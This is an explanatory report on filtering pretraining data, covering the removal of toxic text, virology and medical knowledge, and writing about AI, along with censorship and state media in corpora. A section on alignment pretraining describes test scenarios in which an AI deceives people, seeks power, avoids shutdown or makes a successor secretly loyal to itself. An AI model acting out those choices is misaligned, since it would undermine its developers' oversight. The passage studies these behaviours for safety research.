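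Another approach is to rewrite the offensive part. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find toxic passages and reword them while preserving their meaning, and reports that models trained on the result are less toxic. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes doing this with a general-purpose model that has no special training on toxic text. Rewriting can keep the facts in a rude forum post about bird flu. It is riskier for testimony, because a survivor may quote an abuser's exact words to show what happened, and a milder version would make the abuse seem less serious than it was.

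## Removing dangerous knowledge and what goes with it

A paper on how flu viruses adapt to mammals may help people design vaccines, but a few readers could misuse it. Developers who remove such papers want to limit how much a model can help someone cause harm. However, the same documents often contain harmless knowledge, which is removed too.

### Why developers filter instead of teaching refusal

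A developer can teach a model trained on virology to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge stays in the model, and an unusually worded request may still bring it out. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add other safeguards, such as screening requests, watching for misuse and withdrawing the model if something goes wrong. It loses these options once it publishes the model's parameters, or weights, because anyone can then download a copy and alter it.

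In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company reversed an update to its GPT-4o model after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Its effects are generally harder to undo through further training than those of safeguards added after pretraining, but they are not permanent.

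Several companies say they filter for this purpose. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Casper and colleagues mention one study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, but developers publish too little to explain why it failed there and worked elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. This difference also matters for proposals to remove writing about AI itself.

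### A filter for biological weapons

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others in the table below, they removed every web page that their blocklist flagged. In the final phase, they again used the blocklist alone for one model. For another, they used a classifier to check the flagged documents, which restored nearly half of them.

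The researchers did not test whether the models could help make a weapon. They used the WMDP-Bio questions, which are harmless in themselves.

| Test | No filter | Blocklist in both phases | Blocklist, with a classifier in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biological threats, fill-in | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
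| Everyday physical reasoning | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first two tests, so the filtered models did about as well as chance on the fill-in version. The unfiltered model also had limited expertise, because the team trained it only until it could answer half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer facts, so they might learn dangerous knowledge from the few pages that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

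O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but their tests could easily have missed a small one. Under one filter, the score for guessing the last word of a passage rose by 7 points, and removing virology seems unlikely to have caused that. When scores can move this much for unclear reasons, a fall of one or two points on MMLU is hard to interpret.

### Harmless documents that the filter caught

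The blocklist has 6,178 terms. A random sample of 100 includes "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", and the viruses that cause Newcastle disease and infectious laryngotracheitis, two poultry diseases. A guide to protecting hens from Newcastle disease virus with an inactivated vaccine contains two of these terms, so the filter would have removed it from the web text.

On a labelled test set, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents the researchers wanted to remove, but those made up only 44% of everything it flagged. Its precision is probably lower on the web, because the target documents made up over a third of the test set and are much rarer among ordinary pages.

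Another model in the same project gives a rough idea of the excess. For that model, a page flagged by the blocklist was removed only if the classifier scored some part of it above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. This removed 0.94% of web pages, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone, so by this standard about eight in nine of the pages the blocklist discarded could have stayed. But the classifier was trained mostly on scientific papers, so it may have missed dangerous material in other kinds of writing.

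In the main experiment, the researchers set the classifier much more strictly, so that any score above about 0.01 was enough to remove a document. Random samples of what it removed include:

- a news article about oil prices during the Covid pandemic
- a Wikipedia entry on a basketball tournament that organisers cancelled because of Covid
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering
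- research on Crohn's disease, hepatitis B and the rejection of lung transplants

A model loses little when the pages on oil prices and basketball are removed, because many other pages cover those topics. The hepatitis study is a greater loss, because few other documents are likely to report its findings. The removed scientific papers were often about biomedicine, public health and virology. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to reduce these errors, but they acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

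### Removing words instead of whole documents

One way to lose less harmless knowledge is to cut only the dangerous passages. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this on medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

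Their document filter classed 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Of all documents, 77% contained at least one medical token. Filtering whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves some medical text in the corpus.

The token filter instead replaces each medical token with a marker that hides it, and the model does not learn to predict the hidden token. If $m_i$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, training drives down

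$$-\sum_i m_i\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

In a milder version, called masking, the medical words stay visible as context but still do not count in this sum.

To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford measured how well each model predicted medical text, then estimated how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. The slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by that estimate. For the largest models, it was about 30 with the document filter and over 7,000 with the token filter. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

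The filter directly interferes with predicting text, so exam questions are a fairer test. After training to answer multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall, though token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology.

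### A deliberate gap from the user's side

Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to chat and asked them health questions that people often search for. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers by a factor of at least ten, while document filtering reduced it less.

When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause, while the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model advised checking whether the temperature was below 40°F or 70°F. The model trained with hidden tokens recommended keeping the lungs out of sunlight to prevent lung cancer.

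**None of these replies included a warning that the model had not learned medicine.** The mistakes are easy to spot partly because the models are small. A larger model might make more plausible mistakes, which would be harder for users to notice.

Refusal training can replace some of these wrong answers with an honest "I can't help with that". It may be harder to do on a filtered model, because models that have seen less toxic text can be harder to train out of toxicity. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with hidden tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

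Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material, which is easier than judging whether a sentence is toxic. But in a test on their smallest models, token filtering made text about neurology harder to tell from text about infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but might struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer questions about another.

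Users can sometimes supply the missing information themselves. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models summaries of biology papers, the models answered questions about them well. A vet who has the right paper could therefore still get help with it, but the model would give no hint of the paper to someone who didn't know it existed.

### Losses in neighbouring fields

Medicine and biology overlap, so filtering out one is likely to damage a model's knowledge of the other. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this in *DETER* using their own models, also trained on FineWeb-Edu with medicine as the target. They compared the probability each model assigned to the correct answers to exam questions. The table shows the rise in error compared with an unfiltered model of the same size, about 1 billion parameters, so higher numbers mean a greater loss of knowledge.

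| Method | General knowledge | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Removing tokens | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Removing documents and training against medical text | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

With either kind of filtering, the loss in biology was about a third of the loss in medicine, while general knowledge barely changed. A developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed most of the damage. With document filtering, the loss in biology was between a quarter and just over a third of that in medicine at all four model sizes tested, from 113 million parameters upwards.

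The third method is Glarou and Jaggi's own. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This reduced the model's knowledge of medicine more than either filter did, and it reduced knowledge of biology much less relative to the medical knowledge lost. Some of the loss in biology may be unavoidable, because biology exams cover topics such as human physiology and immunology, which Rathi and Radford class as medicine.

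**The effect on public health is harder to assess because none of these studies reports a separate score for it.** Rathi and Radford counted public health and epidemiology as non-medical, so they meant to keep both. But writing in these fields is full of clinical terms, so a report on bird flu among farm workers might keep its case numbers but lose its description of the symptoms.

O'Brien and colleagues' tests have a similar gap. They checked for side effects with one set of MMLU questions that had no biology and another on school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because these subjects overlap so much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. This is sensible for checking damage to distant subjects, but it excludes the harmless questions that the filter was most likely to affect. Casper and colleagues, including the two lead researchers from that project,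 now list unintended effects on other fields as an open problem.

### Filters in protein models

Some developers of biological models also remove data for safety. These models learn from gene or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the training data for the open version of ESM3 excludes many viral proteins.

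Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. One task was to predict how mutations would affect a protein. Unfiltered models improved on both viral and other proteins as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. Filtered models made only 36% of that improvement on viral proteins, but 99% on other proteins.

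This separation is much cleaner than the one between medicine and biology, probably because a protein database labels each protein with the organism it comes from. Researchers can use those labels to remove viral proteins without guessing from the content, but web pages don't have them.

The loss was uneven across viruses. For the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.34 on tests of retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 on tests of the influenza family. The unfiltered model had been best at modelling retroviruses, so its performance there had further to fall. HIV researchers could therefore lose a useful tool, while the filter would do little to limit what the model can do with influenza.

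A narrower filter achieved much of the same effect. In models with 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) caused about 63% as much loss on viral proteins as removing 4.8% of the data. Broadening the filter had a greater additional effect in larger models. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

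### Marking dangerous passages instead of deleting them

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model needs to know dangerous material to refuse precisely. While training an existing model further, they mark this material with a special token instead of deleting it.

To decide which sentences to mark, they convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then average these representations for sentences with keywords about manipulating organisms, giving $\mu_m$, and for sentences with clinical keywords, giving $\mu_c$. The hazard score of a sentence with representation $e$ is

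$$h=\frac{e\cdot(\mu_m-\mu_c)}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert\mu_m-\mu_c\rVert},$$

which is higher the more the sentence resembles the first group rather than the second. A sentence about altering a virus would usually score higher than one about treating a patient. The researchers marked sentences that scored above 0.15, about 40% of those in a collection of biology papers.

They then trained the model on 2,000 dangerous questions, with the special token before each answer. They also added examples in which the model refuses 500 of the same questions when the token is absent. The company running the model never supplies the token to the public, so users should get the refusal.

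The table shows results for open questions, using a model with 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Dangerous questions refused | Harmless virology questions refused | Harmless virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Refusal training only | 94.7% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| Marking and refusal training | 87.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |

Marking made refusals more selective, but the model still refused nearly a third of the harmless virology questions. There were only 166 of these questions, and the marked model answered 13 more of them correctly than the model with refusal training alone. About 7% of the marked model's replies to dangerous questions still contained details someone could act on, compared with 45% for the original model.

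A model may need little knowledge of a field to refuse every question about it, but much more to refuse only the dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford found that a model without medical knowledge was easier to train to refuse, but their model only had to separate health from everything else. Lee and colleagues wanted to separate dangerous virology from harmless virology. In one experiment they varied how many of the dangerous answers in the training examples were correct, and models that ended up knowing more about the dangerous subject refused more selectively.

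### Who gives up what

Lee and colleagues object that filtering discards text with legitimate uses, and that developers have to retrain a model whenever they change what they count as dangerous. They compared marking with refusal training and with methods that try to erase knowledge after pretraining, but not with a model trained on filtered text, so their results do not show that marking works better than filtering.

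Marking also leaves all the dangerous knowledge in the model, so safety depends on the refusal training and on the company's control of the special token. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that marking does not protect a model whose weights are public. Developers who publish weights therefore have a much stronger reason to filter than companies that keep their models on their own servers. They could limit the collateral loss by filtering more narrowly, and they would need tests in virology and public health to measure the loss that remained.

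Developers could also give selected people access to the removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They expect that a developer could add the removed material later without starting from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a restricted database for trusted users. A university virologist might qualify as a trusted user under either scheme, but a poultry keeper who wants to know why her vaccinated hens are dying would probably have to rely on the filtered model alone.

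## Whether missing text changes a model's values

Developers filter out virology to keep a model ignorant of it, but they can also remove text to try to change how a model behaves. For example, they might remove writing about AI, such as research papers on how AI systems might deceive people, news stories about chatbots going wrong, and science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. A model learns to predict this text along with everything else. If much of it shows AI systems behaving badly, a model prompted with "you are an AI" may behave badly too.

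### Removing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea most directly in *Alignment Pretraining*, comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The first model trained on ordinary text and shared the web-text stage of its training with the unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues' work on biological weapons. For the second model, a blocklist filtered out general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the web text, which the researchers replaced by repeating documents that had passed the filter, keeping the corpus the same size.

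The third and fourth models were trained on all the ordinary text plus extra machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These looked like research papers, news articles, film plots and so on, and described AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions: an aligned one, which fits what the AI's developers intend, and a misaligned one, which would help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid being shut down. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The machine-written documents covered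 the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503, which the researchers held out.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing writing about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on one set and 18 on the other, but adding good examples reduced them much more. A model with both changes chose the misaligned action about 4% of the time on each set, so filtering helped only slightly once the good examples were added.

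Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model was trained on almost no text about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. Their examples of good AI behavior often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, which the filtered model had no chance to learn. This resembles the finding that models trained on some toxic text were easier to steer away from toxicity.

On average, about 2,800 of the good examples covered the situation in each matched question, an advantage that ordinary writing would not have. When the researchers tried stories instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, the results were much weaker. The low score on held-out questions shows that the fourth model had not simply memorised answers, but those questions still came from the same field and offered the same kind of choice.

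### What a choice between two answers can measure

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance. That rate may reflect indifference or confusion more than a settled preference for bad behaviour.

The order of the answers also matters. Each question appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. Order influenced the unfiltered model the most, which would have pulled its score towards 50%. But for most versions of the prompt, the models picked the first answer between 40% and 60% of the time. A model that behaved like the filtered one on 80% of questions and always took the first answer on the rest would pick the first answer 60% of the time and score about 35%. Order therefore probably explains only part of the gap between the filtered model's 31% and the unfiltered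 model's 45%.

Ignorance doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score either, since a model with no idea how an AI behaves should drift towards 50% instead of away from it. That does seem to have happened on a different test. Before post-training, the researchers gave the models a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, with each question addressed to an AI. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave, so its answers moved closer to random. **Removing text about AI can therefore make a model look better on one test of its values and worse on another.**

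Each full training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the researchers trained only one model of each kind and could not measure how much scores vary by chance. The models were also too weak to carry out long tasks with tools. Their answers to the questions show what they predict an AI would do, which is weaker evidence than watching a capable model act.

### After post-training

The effect matters most if it survives post-training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations, then on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse replies. They then repeated the questions with different system prompts, the instructions a company places before a user's message. The table shows misaligned choices on the matched questions.

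| Training text | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Writing about AI removed | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

Without a system prompt, the benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points to 4. When the system prompt described the model as an AI assistant, the benefit was still almost 10 points, and 13 on the held-out questions. The second comparison is fairer because the base models' prompts also described them as AIs. A filter for writing about AI would plausibly matter more when the prompt mentions AI.

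The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. This may be another case in which exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. But when Tice and colleagues added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the post-trained models made misaligned choices about 45% of the time without a system prompt. They have no firm explanation for why timing matters.

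The researchers' post-training was also modest by commercial standards. Its safety examples dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, not with deception or power-seeking by an AI. It also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. More relevant training might shrink the differences. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on far more text, scored 15.2% on the same questions without a system prompt, so there are probably other ways to reach a low rate.

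Filtering had little effect on general ability. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. Adding good examples throughout pretraining lowered the average to 45%.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

Post-training often relies on a reward model, which scores replies so that training can make high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually build it by further training an existing language model on people's choices between replies. Ideally, its scores would depend only on those choices.

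*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it is built on. The study covered ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual freedom and achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about love and relationships lower. One developer had trained reward models of both kinds on the same human preferences, and the Llama version still gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", while the Gemma version gave its highest to variations of "Love".

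The same split appeared in the pretrained models, before any post-training. To see which words best separated the two families, the researchers compared the probabilities that instruction-trained versions gave to each possible answer. If Llama gives word $w$ the probability $P_L(w)$ and Gemma gives it $P_G(w)$, the comparison is

$$\frac{P_L(w)+P_G(w)}{2}\,\log\frac{P_L(w)}{P_G(w)}.$$

The score is positive for words that Llama favours and negative for words that Gemma favours. Its first factor keeps the score close to zero for words that neither model would use. In one comparison of small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with model size. Christian and colleagues also trained their own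 reward models on different sources and amounts of preference data, and report that the difference was surprisingly durable.

Political opinions show a similar link between corpus and model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents used to train three open models and had a classifier judge whether each supported or opposed positions on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. With $S$ supporting documents and $O$ opposing ones, the data's stance on an issue is

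$$\frac{S-O}{S+O},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides. The stances of the data and the models were strongly correlated, at 0.88. Most of the base models already showed this pattern, and it persisted through post-training.

That persistence is weaker evidence than it seems, because post-training pushed in the same direction as pretraining. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in the example conversations used for post-training. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if the two stages conflicted.

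A third study, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* by Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), examined how 14 base and instruction-trained models internally represent five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave each model short descriptions of moral violations and recorded its internal numbers after each one. For each concern, they averaged these numbers and subtracted the average for all the other concerns, which gave a direction in the space of those numbers. They checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. Pushing a model's internal numbers along a direction shifted its moral judgements predictably. Yu and colleagues conclude that this structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training alters parts of it.

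But a model can distinguish cruelty from disloyalty without treating either as worse. The structure suggests that pretraining supplies the moral concepts, but it doesn't show how much pretraining determines the weight a model gives to each.

These three studies compare whole models or whole corpora, so they don't isolate the effect of removing text. Llama and Gemma differ in design, vocabulary and size as well as in training text, which their developers have not released. Nobody can say whether Llama's preference for "Freedom" comes from a filter, an opt-out or something unrelated to missing documents. The political skew that opt-outs can cause, or the dated attitudes in public-domain books, could also carry over into the answers models give users, but these studies did not test either possibility.

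### Censored encyclopedias

Government censorship comes closer to a natural experiment, because it targets some subjects and leaves most others alone. Two large Chinese-language online encyclopedias have very different rules. The government has blocked Chinese Wikipedia completely since 2015, so most readers in mainland China use Baidu Baike. Baidu Baike's editors must register their real names, and every edit goes through review before publication. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, tried to create Baidu Baike entries on the "June Fourth Movement" of 1989 and on Wu'erkaixi, a well-known activist, and received an error message both times.

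Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings trained on the two encyclopedias. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. To measure how favourably an encyclopedia treats a word $t$, they compared it with a set of positive words $A$ and a set of negative words $B$:

$$s(t)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(t,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(t,b).$$

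The cosine is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions, so a higher score means closer links with positive words. The study used two pairs of word lists. One pair reflected themes in Chinese propaganda, with words for stability and prosperity set against words for chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of praise and criticism. In the table, a negative number means Baidu Baike treated the subject less favourably than Wikipedia did. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

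| Subject | Stability or chaos | Praise or criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the differences are what one would expect from censorship, but the last row is an exception. Baidu Baike linked dissidents more strongly with chaos than Wikipedia did, but it also linked them more strongly with general praise. Yang and Roberts also compared Wikipedia with *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, and found no clear hostility to dissidents in the newspaper on either pair of lists. They suggest that Baidu Baike and the newspaper contained too little about these people for their names to form strong associations. Of 18 dissidents, 12 had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia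 than on Baidu Baike, although Baidu Baike was 16 times larger.

The embeddings reflected the party's views where those views filled the text, but showed no consistent view of a person who had mostly vanished from it. This is the best hint in these studies of what missing text does on its own.

These associations also affected a practical task. The researchers trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled examples and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy was nearly identical, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best type of program. But programs using Baidu Baike were more likely than those using Wikipedia to label headlines about freedom or protest as negative. One did so for a headline in which Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does.

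Yang and Roberts say they cannot isolate the effect of censorship from that of other differences between the encyclopedias. The two have different volunteers, and Baidu Baike accepts only government media as sources on sensitive political subjects, so it adds the state's account as well as removing others. Censorship has also affected Chinese Wikipedia, because it can stop people from writing text in the first place. Yang and Roberts cite research on an earlier block of the site, in 2005, which found that even editors outside mainland China contributed less, apparently because they had lost many of their readers.

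### State media in commercial models

Current language models learn from far more than one encyclopedia. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies that looked for the influence of state media on these models.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for text that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found it in 3.1 million Chinese documents, which made up only 1.64% of the Chinese text but was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, where as many as 24% matched.

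Commercial models had apparently learned from state media text. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, they completed it as expected 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web. In a blind comparison of the models' answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, nine people judged the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one 75.3% of the time.

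In the last study, Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries, each the main home of its language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured the government, compared with their answers in English. The models in the original study are now old, so the team repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38 countries and found the same pattern, as team members report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

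Using English as the baseline makes this result harder to interpret. English-language journalists probably write more critically about Turkmenistan's government than about Norway's, so a gap between languages could appear even if the text in Turkmen were fairly neutral. The comparison shows that users get different descriptions of a government depending on their language, but not how much of the difference comes from domestic censorship.

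In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the researchers have no evidence that governments have set out to influence language models. They suspect the pattern is a by-product of how models are trained, but worry that states may exploit it in future.

### Missing criticism and added propaganda

A state that controls its media usually both suppresses criticism and publishes its own account. Waight and colleagues tested the effect of the published account by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the new model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original's in nearly 80% of comparisons. When asked the same question, the original model described China as an autocratic country, while the new model called it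 a democracy.

The researchers warn that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary pretraining. The experiment also added propaganda without removing the critical text from Llama's original training, so it does not test what happens when criticism is missing.

Deleting criticism and adding praise can produce the same balance of opinion but have different consequences. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents that criticise a government's handling of bird flu and 100 that praise it. If censors delete 75 of the critical documents, 25 of the remaining 125 are critical, or 20%. If the government instead publishes 300 more documents of praise, 100 of 500 are critical, which is also 20%. A model might give the same default answer in both cases. But if praise was added, the model could still have learned everything the critics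 reported, and a developer could restore the balance by training less on the official documents. If criticism was deleted, any information that appeared only in those 75 documents is gone, and the developer would have to find it elsewhere, perhaps from journalists in exile.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a history of state media in web corpora, shows both processes. Li, Haider and colleagues extracted 118 million articles by state-funded or state-run outlets from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. They separated outlets that governments control, such as Russia's RT, from editorially independent ones, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the extracted English pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

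Most of the increase came in two jumps. In 2016, pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while those from independent outlets held steady. In late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed much less. The researchers attribute the second jump to publishers opting out of web crawlers, which would raise propaganda's share even if no one published more of it.

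The percentages depend on which outlets count as controlled. The researchers applied 2025 classifications to every year, and the body they relied on had just moved the large US government broadcaster into the controlled group. With 2022 classifications, the rise was from 33% to 82%. All these outlets together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the change could matter for a few political subjects without noticeably altering the corpus as a whole. Some smaller languages are more exposed, with state media supplying 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. Over half of those pages came from controlled outlets.

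Nobody has yet trained otherwise identical models with and without text from the independent outlets to see whether the models' political judgements differ. Letting a model look things up may not solve the problem. In one study, models given a country's state media as reference material shifted their answers about disputed territories towards that country's claims.

### Safety filters and censors

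A state can also order the removals itself. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that methods for making AI safe are equally useful for controlling information, because nothing in the methods determines whose values they serve. A blocklist that finds documents on viruses can find documents on a massacre if someone changes the words it searches for. Classifiers can even recognise a viewpoint that has no fixed vocabulary.

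Prompts cannot bring out knowledge that a model never had, so filtering suits censors as well as developers who publish a model's weights. A censor could, for example, remove accounts of the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square. More precise filters may also make censorship harder to notice. Rathi and Radford removed most of a model's medical knowledge with little effect on its scores in distant subjects, and a censor would want the same precision.

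Ball and Hackemann say this is already happening. They cite *Financial Times* reporting that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out problematic information and compiling lists of sensitive keywords. *People's Daily* has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models.

The paper itself discusses some of the replies to this argument. Governments could censor before safety filters existed, and they can ban foreign models, as China does. Pretraining a large model also takes money and expertise that few censors have, although a state can force a company to do the work. In democracies, courts and laws offer some protection. Ball and Hackemann accept this but point out that the protection depends on enforcement, and that in the United States the constitutional right to free speech might even protect a company that slants its own model.

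The most important reply is that the two uses differ in purpose and accountability. Filtering out instructions for making a biological weapon protects people from a specific danger, and developers can explain it openly, whereas filtering out criticism of the government protects the people in power. Ball and Hackemann draw a similar distinction. They do not want safety research to stop, but they count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

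This answers the claim that safety filtering and censorship are morally equivalent, but not the worry that safety filtering supplies tools for censorship. It also makes secrecy a problem for well-meaning developers, because their users cannot tell an accidental gap from a censored subject. Ball and Hackemann therefore want developers to give access to their policies and data, at least to independent auditors. They also want tests for suppressed information that work without a developer's help, since a government that orders censorship is unlikely to allow an audit.

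## How to audit a corpus for what is missing

Auditors with access to a developer's pipeline can count what each filter discards. Outsiders have to infer the removals from the finished corpus, or from the model alone if the corpus is secret. A full audit from the inside has six steps, which combine methods that researchers have mostly used separately:

1. Keep a random sample of what each filter removes, along with a matching sample of what it keeps.
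2. Label both samples by topic, source, language, and author or subject group.
3. Compare the groups' retention rates, with a margin of error.
4. Search the finished corpus for the facts in the removed documents.
5. Ask people to judge the harm of keeping each document and the harm of removing it.
6. Train paired models where a gap looks serious.

### Sampling and labelling

An auditor can't calculate a retention rate from a sample of removed documents alone. If the sample contains 300 forum posts, the auditor still needs to know how many forum posts the filter kept. The simplest solution is to pick documents at random before any filtering and record what each filter does to them.

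An audit needs a large sample to cover rare groups. If a group wrote 0.05% of the pages, an auditor would have to sample about 2 million pages to get 1,000 written by that group. In their audit of filters and guardrails, Stranisci and colleagues analysed only the world regions with at least 50 sentences, which left out seven of the seventeen.

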